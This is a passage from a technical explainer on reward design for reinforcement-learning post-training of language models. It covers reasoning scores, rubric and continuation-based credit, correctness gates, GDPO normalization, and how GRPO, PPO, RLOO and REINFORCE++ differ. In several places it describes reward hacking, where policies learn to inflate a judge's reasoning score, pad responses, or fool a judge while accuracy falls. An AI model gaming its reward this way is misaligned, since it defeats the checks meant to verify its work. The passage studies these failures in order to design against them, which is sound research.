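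The first test was whether the highest-scoring reasoning tended to lead to the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a randomly chosen response was right 67.2% of the time, and the response with the highest DRM score was right 78.6% of the time. Choosing by coherence alone also gave 78.6%, while choosing by confidence alone gave 65.4%, which is worse than choosing at random. On the two other models, the full score and coherence alone differed by at most 0.2 points. Nearly all the useful information therefore came from the large reward model that scores coherence. Its scores come without explanations, which weakens the claim that separate dimensions make the reward easy to interpret.

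To train each model, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 of its responses per prompt and used DPO to favour the one with the highest DRM score over the one with the lowest. This worked better than favouring a random right answer over a random wrong one. The result shows that a score for reasoning can be a useful training signal. It doesn't isolate the effect of scoring reasoning instead of answers, because the DRM pairs also drew on the judgement of a 70-billion-parameter model, while the other pairs used only the correct answers.

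The confidence score would work poorly for open-ended answers. If each token has a log-probability of −0.1, a one-token answer scores −0.1 and a 200-token recommendation about the nurse scores −20. The average for the reasoning hardly changes with length, so the shortest recommendation would usually get the highest confidence score.

### Factual and process criteria

A rubric can describe good reasoning more specifically than a general score for coherence. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use factual criteria to check intermediate and final results, and process criteria to check whether the response takes the essential steps and uses valid logic. Their method, RGR-GRPO, starts from about 10,000 questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 writes a full solution to each question, the developers discard solutions with wrong final answers, and o3 then writes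 a weighted rubric based on each remaining solution. During training, a 32-billion-parameter judge model marks each criterion as met or not.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. However, a response that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward of 1, regardless of how many process criteria it meets. Bi and colleagues made this exception so that the policy could find valid routes other than the one in o3's solution.

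Suppose the factual criteria have weights of 3 and 2, and the process criteria 2 and 1. A response that gets the first fact right, the second wrong, and meets both process criteria scores (3 + 2 + 1)/8 = 0.75. A response that gets both facts right through invalid logic scores 1. The process criteria therefore give partial credit to responses that get facts wrong, but don't penalize invalid reasoning that leads to correct facts. As in ordinary GRPO, each response gets one number, and all its tokens share the credit.

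In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the process criteria made little difference. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 52.3% with an outcome reward, 53.5% with the factual criteria alone and 53.7% with both kinds. Using the rubric to guide the policy helped more, raising accuracy to 55.2% with the factual criteria and 55.8% with both. When none of the first seven rollouts met every criterion, the policy rewrote the best one using its unmet criteria as guidance, and the rewrite became the eighth rollout in the group.

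These benchmarks score final answers, so they could miss improvements in the reasoning. The factual criteria also depend on a correct solution. A developer could still write process criteria for a question such as the nurse's dilemma, but the rule that grants full marks for the facts would leave the quality of the argument unscored.

### The change in the chance of success

A different method measures whether each step made a correct answer more likely. The training program cuts a rollout at several points, has the policy write new continuations from each cut, and records how many reach the right answer. If three of four continuations succeed, the estimated chance of success at that point is 0.75. The credit for a step is the change from its start to its end:

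$$c_m = V_m - V_{m-1}$$

where V with index m is the estimated chance of success after step m.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the estimated chance of success is 0.5 before the first, 0.75 before the second and 0.25 before the third. The final answer is wrong, so the estimate after the third step is 0.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
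| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The first step raised the chance of a correct answer, and the second lowered it the most. The credits sum to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance at the start (0.5). An outcome reward with a baseline of 0.5 would also give the whole response −0.5, but only the step credits show where the loss occurred. If the answer had been correct, the third step would have received a credit of +0.75.

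Singh and colleagues add these credits to GRPO's usual advantage. If half the rollouts in a group are right, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, and its three steps get −0.75, −1.5 and −1.25 after the credits are added. Training still discourages the helpful first step, though less than the other two.

This method needs no step labels, and the cuts can fall at fixed positions, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. But it needs a verifier to check every continuation, and in an open-ended task a judge would have to score each one.

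### What the continuations cost

Singh and colleagues tested whether better credit assignment is worth the extra text. They ran 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though many of these runs concerned the choice of training prompts. They fixed the main hypotheses and comparisons in advance and gave the methods equal budgets of generated tokens and of training time. They tried the sampled step reward only on the four Qwen models, and the main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

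The policy solved mathematics problems with numeric answers in at most 380 tokens. To compute the step reward, the program cut each rollout at five points and sampled four continuations from each, or 20 per rollout. After equal numbers of updates, the policy trained with the step reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the outcome reward. But the continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated in the step-reward run. When each method had generated 12.25 million tokens, the step-reward policy had received 50 updates, compared with 584 for the outcome-reward policy, and was 14.3 points less accurate.

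Counting only tokens exaggerates how much compute the step reward needs. A program can generate continuations in large batches, and the policy never trains on them, so each continuation takes less time than a rollout. On one processor, the run with the step reward used up its tokens in 0.14 hours, and the run with the outcome reward took 0.43. When Singh and colleagues compared the policies after equal training time, the step reward still trailed by 7.8 points. They hadn't planned this comparison or the one at equal updates, but the deficit appeared in all twelve pairs of runs.

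Sampling fewer continuations took less compute and was nearly as informative. The table shows the step reward's lead (+) or deficit (−) in percentage points, averaged over twelve new pairs of runs.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens they used | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

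The equal-time comparisons stop early, when the faster run has used up its tokens. In a further planned study, Singh and colleagues allowed responses of up to 768 tokens and trained every version for as long as the outcome reward needed to reach its token budget. The deficit shrank to 3.3 points with four continuations. With one, it was 1.1 points, which could be chance. The version that trained on the continuations instead of discarding them trailed by 5.2 points because the additional updates took so long.

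A learned critic needs no continuations because it predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state. With the same number of tokens, its two versions finished 0.4 points behind and 0.7 points ahead of the outcome reward. But the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time both versions finished behind the outcome reward, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

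Using compute to choose better prompts worked somewhat better. Before generating anything, the program predicted how often the policy would solve each of 24 candidate prompts, then trained mostly on those with a predicted success rate closest to half. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another at equal tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 at equal time. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. Doubling the ordinary method's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of these results, and in one model most of the gain disappeared with twice the training. Part of an apparent gain from a new reward may also come from a poorly tuned baseline.

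The limits on response length also affected the results. With 380 tokens, 73% of the untrained policy's responses were cut off, so the policies had to learn to finish in time, and methods with more updates gave them more chances to learn this. With 768 tokens, only 20% were cut off, and the deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 to 6.6 points. Larger models, longer reasoning and other subjects could also change how the methods compare. Singh and colleagues adapted earlier methods instead of reproducing them. One of these, VinePPO, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step. Its developers reported that it outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

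### When a judge reads the trace once

These results may not apply to a judge, because reading a response is much faster than writing 20 continuations of it. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it must generate new text one token at a time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter scorer read each response once, and a training step took only about 1.1 times as long as in ordinary GRPO, so a small improvement per update could justify the extra time.

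A judge can still require a lot of compute. DRM's largest scorer has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter policies it helped to train, so it needs roughly nine times as much compute for each token it reads. A judge that checks 20 criteria in separate calls reads the response 20 times, and one that reasons before each verdict must also generate text. Bi and colleagues gave all their methods 400 training steps, so their comparison doesn't account for the judge's compute. Repeating it at equal training time would show whether the small gain from the process criteria justifies the extra compute.

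The rewards also measure different things. Sampled continuations estimate the chance of passing the verifier that checks the final answer, so a policy gains little from reasoning that merely looks sound. A judge's score has no such check, so a policy can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. In the nurse's dilemma, sampling continuations wouldn't remove this weakness, because the same judge would have to score them all, adding 20 verdicts for each rollout.

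## How are rewards for the answer and for the reasoning combined?

Rewards for the answer and for the reasoning have different weaknesses, so many designers use both. The rule that combines the two scores determines which responses training favours, and a poor rule can give a wrong answer with polished reasoning a higher reward than a right answer.

### Adding the two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

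$$r_i = a_i + w\,q_i$$

Here a is the answer score, q is the reasoning score, and w is the weight on the reasoning. A gate is a stricter rule, which counts the reasoning score only if the answer is right:

$$r_i = a_i + \mathbf{1}[a_i = 1]\; w\,q_i$$

Suppose the policy generates four rollouts for one prompt, and the reasoning score has a weight of 2. The table shows the reward under each rule and the advantage that GRPO computes from it.

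| Rollout | Answer | Reasoning | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well reasoned | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | +1.29 | 2.8 | +1.44 |
| Right, poorly reasoned | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 1.6 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.22 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Wrong, poorly reasoned | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.51 | 0 | −0.93 |

When the rewards for the answer and the reasoning are summed, the polished wrong answer gets a higher reward than the poorly reasoned right one, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. With the gate, training makes both right answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely.

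A smaller weight would also restore the order. A wrong answer can outscore a right one only if w times the gap in their reasoning scores is more than 1, which is impossible when w is at most 1 and the reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1. But a smaller weight doesn't help when all four answers in a group are wrong. The answer scores are then equal, so the reasoning scores alone determine the update, and GRPO cancels their weight when it divides by the standard deviation. On hard prompts where every answer is wrong, a policy trained on the sum therefore learns entirely from the reasoning scorer.

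### Evidence for gates

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested a gate on programming problems, where unit tests decide whether an answer is right. They first had a model write reasoning for problems from a collection of 24,000, along with improved and deliberately flawed versions of it. They then trained a scorer to prefer the better version in each pair. In reinforcement learning, a response earned 1 for the required format and 1 if its program passed every test. It also earned the scorer's rating of its reasoning, between 0 and 1, but only if the program passed.

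The policy, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 50.4% on the coding benchmarks before training. It reached 54.9% with rewards for format and tests alone, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score added. On mathematics, with a different policy and the same scorer, the gate raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%. But the two versions tied on one of the three mathematics benchmarks, and the 6.6-point gain on AIME 2024 is a difference of two problems out of 30.

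Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules for the first 500 training steps. One added the reasoning score whether or not the program worked. The other multiplied it by the share of tests passed, so a program that failed one test in ten kept 90% of its reasoning reward. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and plain addition did worst. Under plain addition, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving.

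The weight in that experiment was 1, so no failed program could outscore a working one. Plain addition must therefore have caused the harm in some other way. A likely source is the groups in which every program failed, because the policy could increase its reward there only by getting a higher score for its reasoning.

The scorer was not very accurate. On 219 pairs of reasoning traces that people had checked, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gate limited the harm from the scorer's errors but didn't remove it. When every program in a group passes, the answer reward gives no signal and the gated reasoning score supplies one. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that the scorer's errors have their full effect in those groups.

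A gate can work without an answer that a program can check. The final part of each problem in Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, usually asks for a proof. A judge compares the response with a human-written solution, decides whether it is correct, and gives its reasoning a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\; p/4) & \text{if the judge accepts the proof} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

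An accepted proof therefore earns between 0.7 and 1. Tu and colleagues wanted a gate because the question states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy the conclusion and put invalid steps before it. When they removed the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses got a process score of at least 3, and 3 was the highest score the judge's instructions allowed for a wrong response.

Accuracy was 39.1% without a gate, 41.3% with a soft gate that still gave wrong responses some reward, and 45.7% with the hard gate. This order matches ReCode's, but the test set had only 46 problems, so the difference between the lowest and highest accuracy is about three problems.

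*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few processors, mentions a run with the same symptom, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises but test results fall, Verma advises looking at each component of the reward separately, and gating the reward on correctness once a policy has begun to exploit a combination of several objectives. The book mentions the run only in passing, in its preface, so the run illustrates the problem but is not evidence that a gate fixes it.

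A gate ensures that right answers earn more than wrong ones, but a right answer can still have a negative advantage. If four rollouts earn 2.8, 2.8, 1.6 and 0, the mean is 1.8, so training makes the right answer that earned 1.6 less likely. A designer may want this if the reasoning is bad, but it is riskier when the reasoning score depends on agreement with one particular solution. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives 0.25 for a right answer and up to 0.86 more for intermediate results that match those of a reference solution. The gate prevents this large weight from rewarding polished wrong answers, which can earn only the 0.10 for format. But a right answer reached by another valid method may match few of the reference's intermediate results, and its reward can then fall below the group's average.

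### When every answer in the group is wrong

Under a gate, a group with no right answers produces no update. This is common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts get the same answer score is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that all eight rollouts are wrong is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.1. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured this problem on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, no sampled answer was right on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in a harder set. One pass through the training data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

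A fallback rule uses the reasoning score only where the answer scores don't differ:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \text{normalized } a_i & \text{if the answer scores differ} \\ \text{normalized } q_i & \text{if they are all equal} \end{cases}$$

In the example with four rollouts, the answer scores differ, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reasoning has no effect. Agrawal and colleagues use the fallback only when every answer is wrong, because they consider a prompt solved when every answer is right. This is nearly the reverse of ReCode, which rewards reasoning only when the answer is right.

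VeriGate's reasoning scores come from a process reward model. A step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the response:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} s_{i,k}$$

where s is the score of step k in rollout i. The program subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation, so different steps of one response can get different advantages. The idea is that a good step should lead to more good steps.

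The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the scores that Agrawal and colleagues list for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 24.8 |
| Answer only, with a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
| Sums of later step scores only | 21.7 |
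| VeriGate: sums of later step scores, with the gate | 27.8 |

The improvement of about 20% given in the abstract is an average of relative gains. VeriGate beats the answer reward by 3.0 percentage points for this model and by 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO gets more than half of the gain without any step scores.

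The results show much more clearly that dropping the answer reward hurts accuracy. A policy trained only on the product of the step scores was less than half as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO, and adding the gate restored the lost accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues instead used both rewards for every prompt, adding the answer reward to the step scores at several weights, accuracy didn't improve consistently.

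VeriGate and ReCode appear to disagree about whether to score the reasoning behind wrong answers. They may both be right, since a wrong solution often contains several correct steps. A scorer that rates each step can rate those steps higher than the rest, while ReCode's scorer gives the whole trace a single number. VeriGate's comparison of the two kinds of score supports this explanation only weakly, because step-level scoring leads by just 1.1 points with the gate in place.

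The sums also create an incentive to write more steps, which Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a six-step response has a sum of 3.0, compared with 1.5 for a three-step response. The longer response gets more credit at its start although its steps are no better. The program splits responses into steps at blank lines, so a policy might earn more credit by adding blank lines. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a prompt by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, but their proof doesn't cover a policy that lengthens only some of its responses.

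Another remedy keeps the reward checkable by making the question easier. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, prepare a chain of sub-questions for each training problem, each with an answer that a program can verify. If fewer than half of the eight rollouts for a problem are right, the policy tries again with the sub-questions in its prompt, but without their answers. The reward for this second attempt is

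$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{sub-questions right before the first mistake}}{m} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{everything right}]$$

where m is the number of sub-questions. Suppose there are four. A rollout that gets the first two right and misses the third earns 0.25, even if it guesses the fourth correctly. One that gets all four right but misses the main question earns 0.5. A group that would have scored 0 throughout can now produce different rewards, and no judge is involved.

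In a second stage, the policy trains on the original problems again, this time with a reward for its reasoning. This reward is gated on correctness, so a wrong answer earns 0. If the answer is correct, a judge labels each step of the solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, reduced for the other kinds of step and for length.

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks and response length for an 8-billion-parameter model, trained separately on two sets of 2,400 problems.

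| Training | DAPO-Math accuracy (%) | Tokens | Big-Math accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 55.8 | 6,936 | 53.6 | 8,228 |
| With sub-questions | 65.9 | 6,948 | 62.4 | 6,245 |
| Followed by the gated reasoning reward | 66.4 | 5,815 | 64.8 | 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions. The version trained only on the answer reward had as many optimizer updates as the two stages combined, so extra updates don't explain the gain. But the sub-question stage also used a separate model to write the sub-questions and a second set of responses from the policy for every hard problem, and these may explain part of the gain.

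The gated reward mainly changed the reasoning. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from the full method and one from training with the answer reward alone, and preferred the full method's solution overall in 70.5% of pairs. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the method's two stages.

Accuracy can fall in the second stage even with a gate. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried several other rewards after the sub-question stage. When the same judge gave each correct solution one overall score, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 64.0%. Removing the penalties for bad steps lowered it to 60.9%, and removing the credit for useful steps lowered it to 58.8%. All of these rewards gave wrong answers zero, so a wrong answer could never outscore a right one. Mixing the two stages from the start reached only 61.0%, possibly because too few answers passed the gate early in training.

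### What normalizing the sum loses

Even a well-designed total reward can lose information when GRPO converts it into advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and a group of two rollouts. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better rollout earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, so GRPO reinforces a rollout no more strongly for earning both rewards than for earning one.

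H²R used groups of two. If both proofs in a group are accepted, with process scores of 3 and 2, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. If the second proof fails instead, the rewards are 0.9 and 0. Ordinary normalization removes the difference in the size of these gaps, so the first proof gets the same advantage over the second in both cases.

GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

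$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where k runs over the rewards. A rollout that beats its rival on one reward now gets +0.71, and one that beats it on both gets +1.41. The program then rescales the results across the whole batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO can still give equal advantages to rollouts with different rewards. Suppose three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages where GRPO gives none. But the normalized scores on the two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when the rewards are weighted equally.

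The paper compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. When the task was calling software tools, the model was rewarded for making the correct call and for using the correct format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish total rewards of 1 and 2, but the model never learned the format when trained that way.

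For mathematics, models earned one reward for a right answer and another for keeping the response to at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of AIME problems, but most of its responses exceeded the limit. After training, it solved 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. The length reward was easier to earn than the reward for a right answer, so the policies improved on it first. Cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often they exceeded the limit. Letting only right answers earn the length reward worked better. It raised accuracy to 57.7% with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, although more responses exceeded the limit.

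On coding problems with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed a similar share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer programs with bugs and fewer overlong responses. Software computed all the rewards in these experiments, and a judge's opinion of the reasoning is noisier than such rewards. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in the book's own runs.

Separate normalization doesn't replace a gate. In the example with four rollouts and a weight of 2 on reasoning, GDPO gives the polished wrong answer an advantage of +0.96 and the poorly reasoned right answer −0.40 before batch rescaling, compared with +0.22 and 0 under the plain sum. The reasoning scores vary less than the answer scores in this group, so normalizing them separately increases their influence.

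The effect is worse when a reward hardly varies. Suppose two right answers have reasoning scores of 0.80, two wrong ones have 0.81, and both rewards have weight 1.

| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GRPO advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| GDPO, answer part | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| GDPO, reasoning part | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| GDPO total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

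A difference of 0.01 in the judge's score cancels the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO avoids this in this case because it divides the total reward by a standard deviation that comes mostly from the answer scores.

One precaution is to ignore a reward when its scores are nearly equal within a group. Li and colleagues' StructReward similarly skips any group whose total rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001. That threshold would be far too low for a judge's reasoning scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.005 in the example. A designer could instead have the judge score each response several times, then ignore differences between responses that are no larger than the variation in its scores for the same response. Applying the correctness gate to the reasoning scores before normalizing them would also prevent the cancellation in this example, because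 the wrong answers would then have reasoning scores of 0.

### A gate without a checkable answer

Nothing in the gate's formula requires a right answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues write it in a more general form, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold t:

$$r_i = g_i + \mathbf{1}[g_i \ge t]\; w\,q_i$$

For an open-ended task, the difficulty is to find a gate score g that is more trustworthy than the reasoning score q.

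A few essential criteria could serve as a gate. For the nurse whose colleague gave the wrong dose, a response might have to address both the safety of future patients and the consequences for the colleague before the quality of its argument counts. RLR³, the rubric method in which programs check some of the criteria, uses this kind of gate in training. Its reported gain is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributes.

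The list of essential criteria has to be short because the judge's mistakes add up. If each verdict is right 92% of the time and mistakes are independent, a response that meets every essential criterion passes the gate 85% of the time when there are two criteria, but only 61% of the time when there are six. With six, the other 39% of these responses earn no credit even for sound reasoning.

A veto works the other way round and withholds the whole reward if a response contains a serious fault. Under the short rubric for the nurse's dilemma, a response could advise altering the patient's chart and still earn half marks. A veto would reduce that to zero. The policy could still recommend reporting at once or giving the colleague a day, because the veto excludes only advice that nobody should defend. But a blank response passes every veto because it contains no faults, so the rest of the reward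 has to require some content. The methods in ReCode, H²R, VeriGate and SCOPE-RL all depend on correctness, and none of their experiments tests a veto of this kind.

H²R provides direct evidence for a gate based on a reference answer in the small comparison on 46 problems. A reference answer suits a proof because every acceptable response must establish the same claim. In the nurse's dilemma, such a gate would reject sound arguments for any conclusion other than the reference. A safer gate would check only the facts that every acceptable response must respect, such as that the patient came to no harm.

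All three kinds of gate usually need a judge, which makes them easier to exploit than ReCode's unit tests. In H²R, the judge gives the verdict on the proof and the process score in the same reply, so a response that fools the judge can open the gate and raise its process score at the same time. Tu and colleagues checked for this by having two other models judge the same answers. In the condition with the best results, the training judge accepted 19 of 46 proofs, and the others accepted 18 and 17. That suggests little exploitation, but the policy had trained on only 105 problems. Using a different model for the gate would require a policy to fool two judges, though the same trick may work on both.

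## How do the methods that compare answers within a group work, and how do they differ?

Training methods can turn the same rewards into quite different updates. Most of the methods below fit one formula. For a prompt with G rollouts, the parameters move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{r_i - b_i}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

where r is the reward of rollout i, b is its baseline, s is a scale, and L determines how much of the advantage each token gets. The methods differ in these three choices and in clipping, the limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move a probability.

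### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE, the oldest method, sets s and L to 1. Its simplest baseline is the running average of all rewards so far. This needs no extra model, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of the prompt.

PPO takes its baseline from a critic, whose prediction of the reward changes with every token. A token can therefore get a positive advantage for raising that prediction, even if the final reward is low. The setting λ controls how much the advantage relies on these predictions. The advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction when λ is 1, and the change in the prediction from one token to the next when λ is 0. Low values reduce noise in the update but add error from the critic.

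Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, varied λ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They suggest that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates contain little noise to remove. PPO can also require four models in memory: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

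PPO needs clipping because training programs usually split a batch of rollouts into parts and update the policy after each part. The later updates then use text from a slightly older policy. PPO weights each token by the ratio w of its new probability to its old one, and replaces the advantage A with

$$\min\big(wA,\;\text{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

If ε is 0.2 and a token starts with a probability of 0.10, the objective gives no incentive to raise the probability above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative.

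Clipping matters more when training involves many updates per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference. The GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping did nothing. *DAPO* used 16 updates per batch.

### RLOO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the average reward of the other rollouts as the baseline for each rollout. Writing r̄ for the mean of the whole group, its advantage is

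$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j \;=\; r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} \;=\; \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean of the other three scores gives a right answer 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Subtracting the mean of all four gives it 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and multiplying that by 4/3 also gives 2/3.

The theoretical reason for leaving a rollout out of its own baseline is that a baseline should not depend on the sampled response, and the group mean does. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows mathematically that including the rollout only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

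Within any one group, RLOO's advantages are proportional to GRPO's. RLOO's scaling factor is the same for every group of a given size, while GRPO's depends on how much the rewards in the group vary. RLOO also treats the whole response as a single action, so it doesn't clip individual tokens or divide by length.

### GRPO's length bias

GRPO sets L to the length of the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward multiplies the advantage A by a sum over tokens. GRPO uses an average over tokens instead, which has the same effect as dividing A by the length.

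| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Per token, training reinforces the short right answer twice as strongly as the long right one, and penalizes the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as the short wrong one. The policy therefore learns to write short right answers and long wrong ones. When a judge scores the responses, any response below the group's mean is penalized as a wrong answer would be, so padding a weak argument reduces its penalty per token.

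*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The paper argues that the same bias may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

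In its averages for that model, wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterward, so the gap did not widen in relative terms. This comparison is inconclusive because training also changed which questions the model got wrong, and the remaining ones were probably harder. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers more direct evidence that wrong answers cause the growth in length. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones.

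The bias is not peculiar to GRPO. All five open-source PPO programs that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined also divided by response length.

### The standard deviation and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's other division, by the group's standard deviation, changes how much each prompt counts. If a share p of the answers is right, the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

With 8 right answers out of 16, s is 0.5, so dividing by s doubles every difference from the mean. With one right answer out of 16, s is 0.24, so it multiplies the differences by 4.1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias because it gives very easy and very hard prompts more influence.

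Only the rare answer to such a prompt gets a larger advantage than the answers to an evenly split one, although Verma describes the prompts themselves as getting larger advantages. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets +3.87 and each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.26. The average size of these advantages is 0.48, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without division by the standard deviation, the averages would be 0.12 and 0.5. The division therefore doubles the hard prompt's relative influence, but the evenly split prompt still has more.

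Dr. GRPO, the fix proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes both divisions by setting s to 1 and L to a constant, such as the maximum response length. Its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by (G − 1)/G, and it keeps PPO's clipping.

It also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The paper argues that this penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule-based verifier is accurate on any text. That argument does not apply to open-ended tasks, where a judge's accuracy may well fall as the policy's writing changes. DAPO drops the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

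### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division by a standard deviation but calculates it over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. Its version for reasoning tasks first subtracts each group's mean, then divides all the results by that standard deviation. Groups whose rewards differ more therefore keep larger advantages.

They object to GRPO mainly because it estimates the standard deviation from the same four or eight rewards that it then divides. An unusually high reward increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the reward's own advantage. They prove that GRPO's expected advantage is therefore not proportional to the true one. The distortion fades as the number of rewards grows, so they estimate the standard deviation from the batch instead.

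They also write, incorrectly, that the advantage explodes when all the rewards in a group are similar. The differences from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation s, so no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four. The multiplier 1/s does grow without limit, and with it the influence of tiny differences.

Another version of REINFORCE++ samples one response per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. This allows more prompts for the same number of rollouts. It also stops a response from getting a positive advantage just for being the best of a bad group. If four responses to a prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, GRPO gives the last two an advantage of +1, whereas a batch average of 0.6 would make all four advantages negative. But this baseline brings back REINFORCE's weakness, since a good response to a hard prompt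 can score below the batch average.

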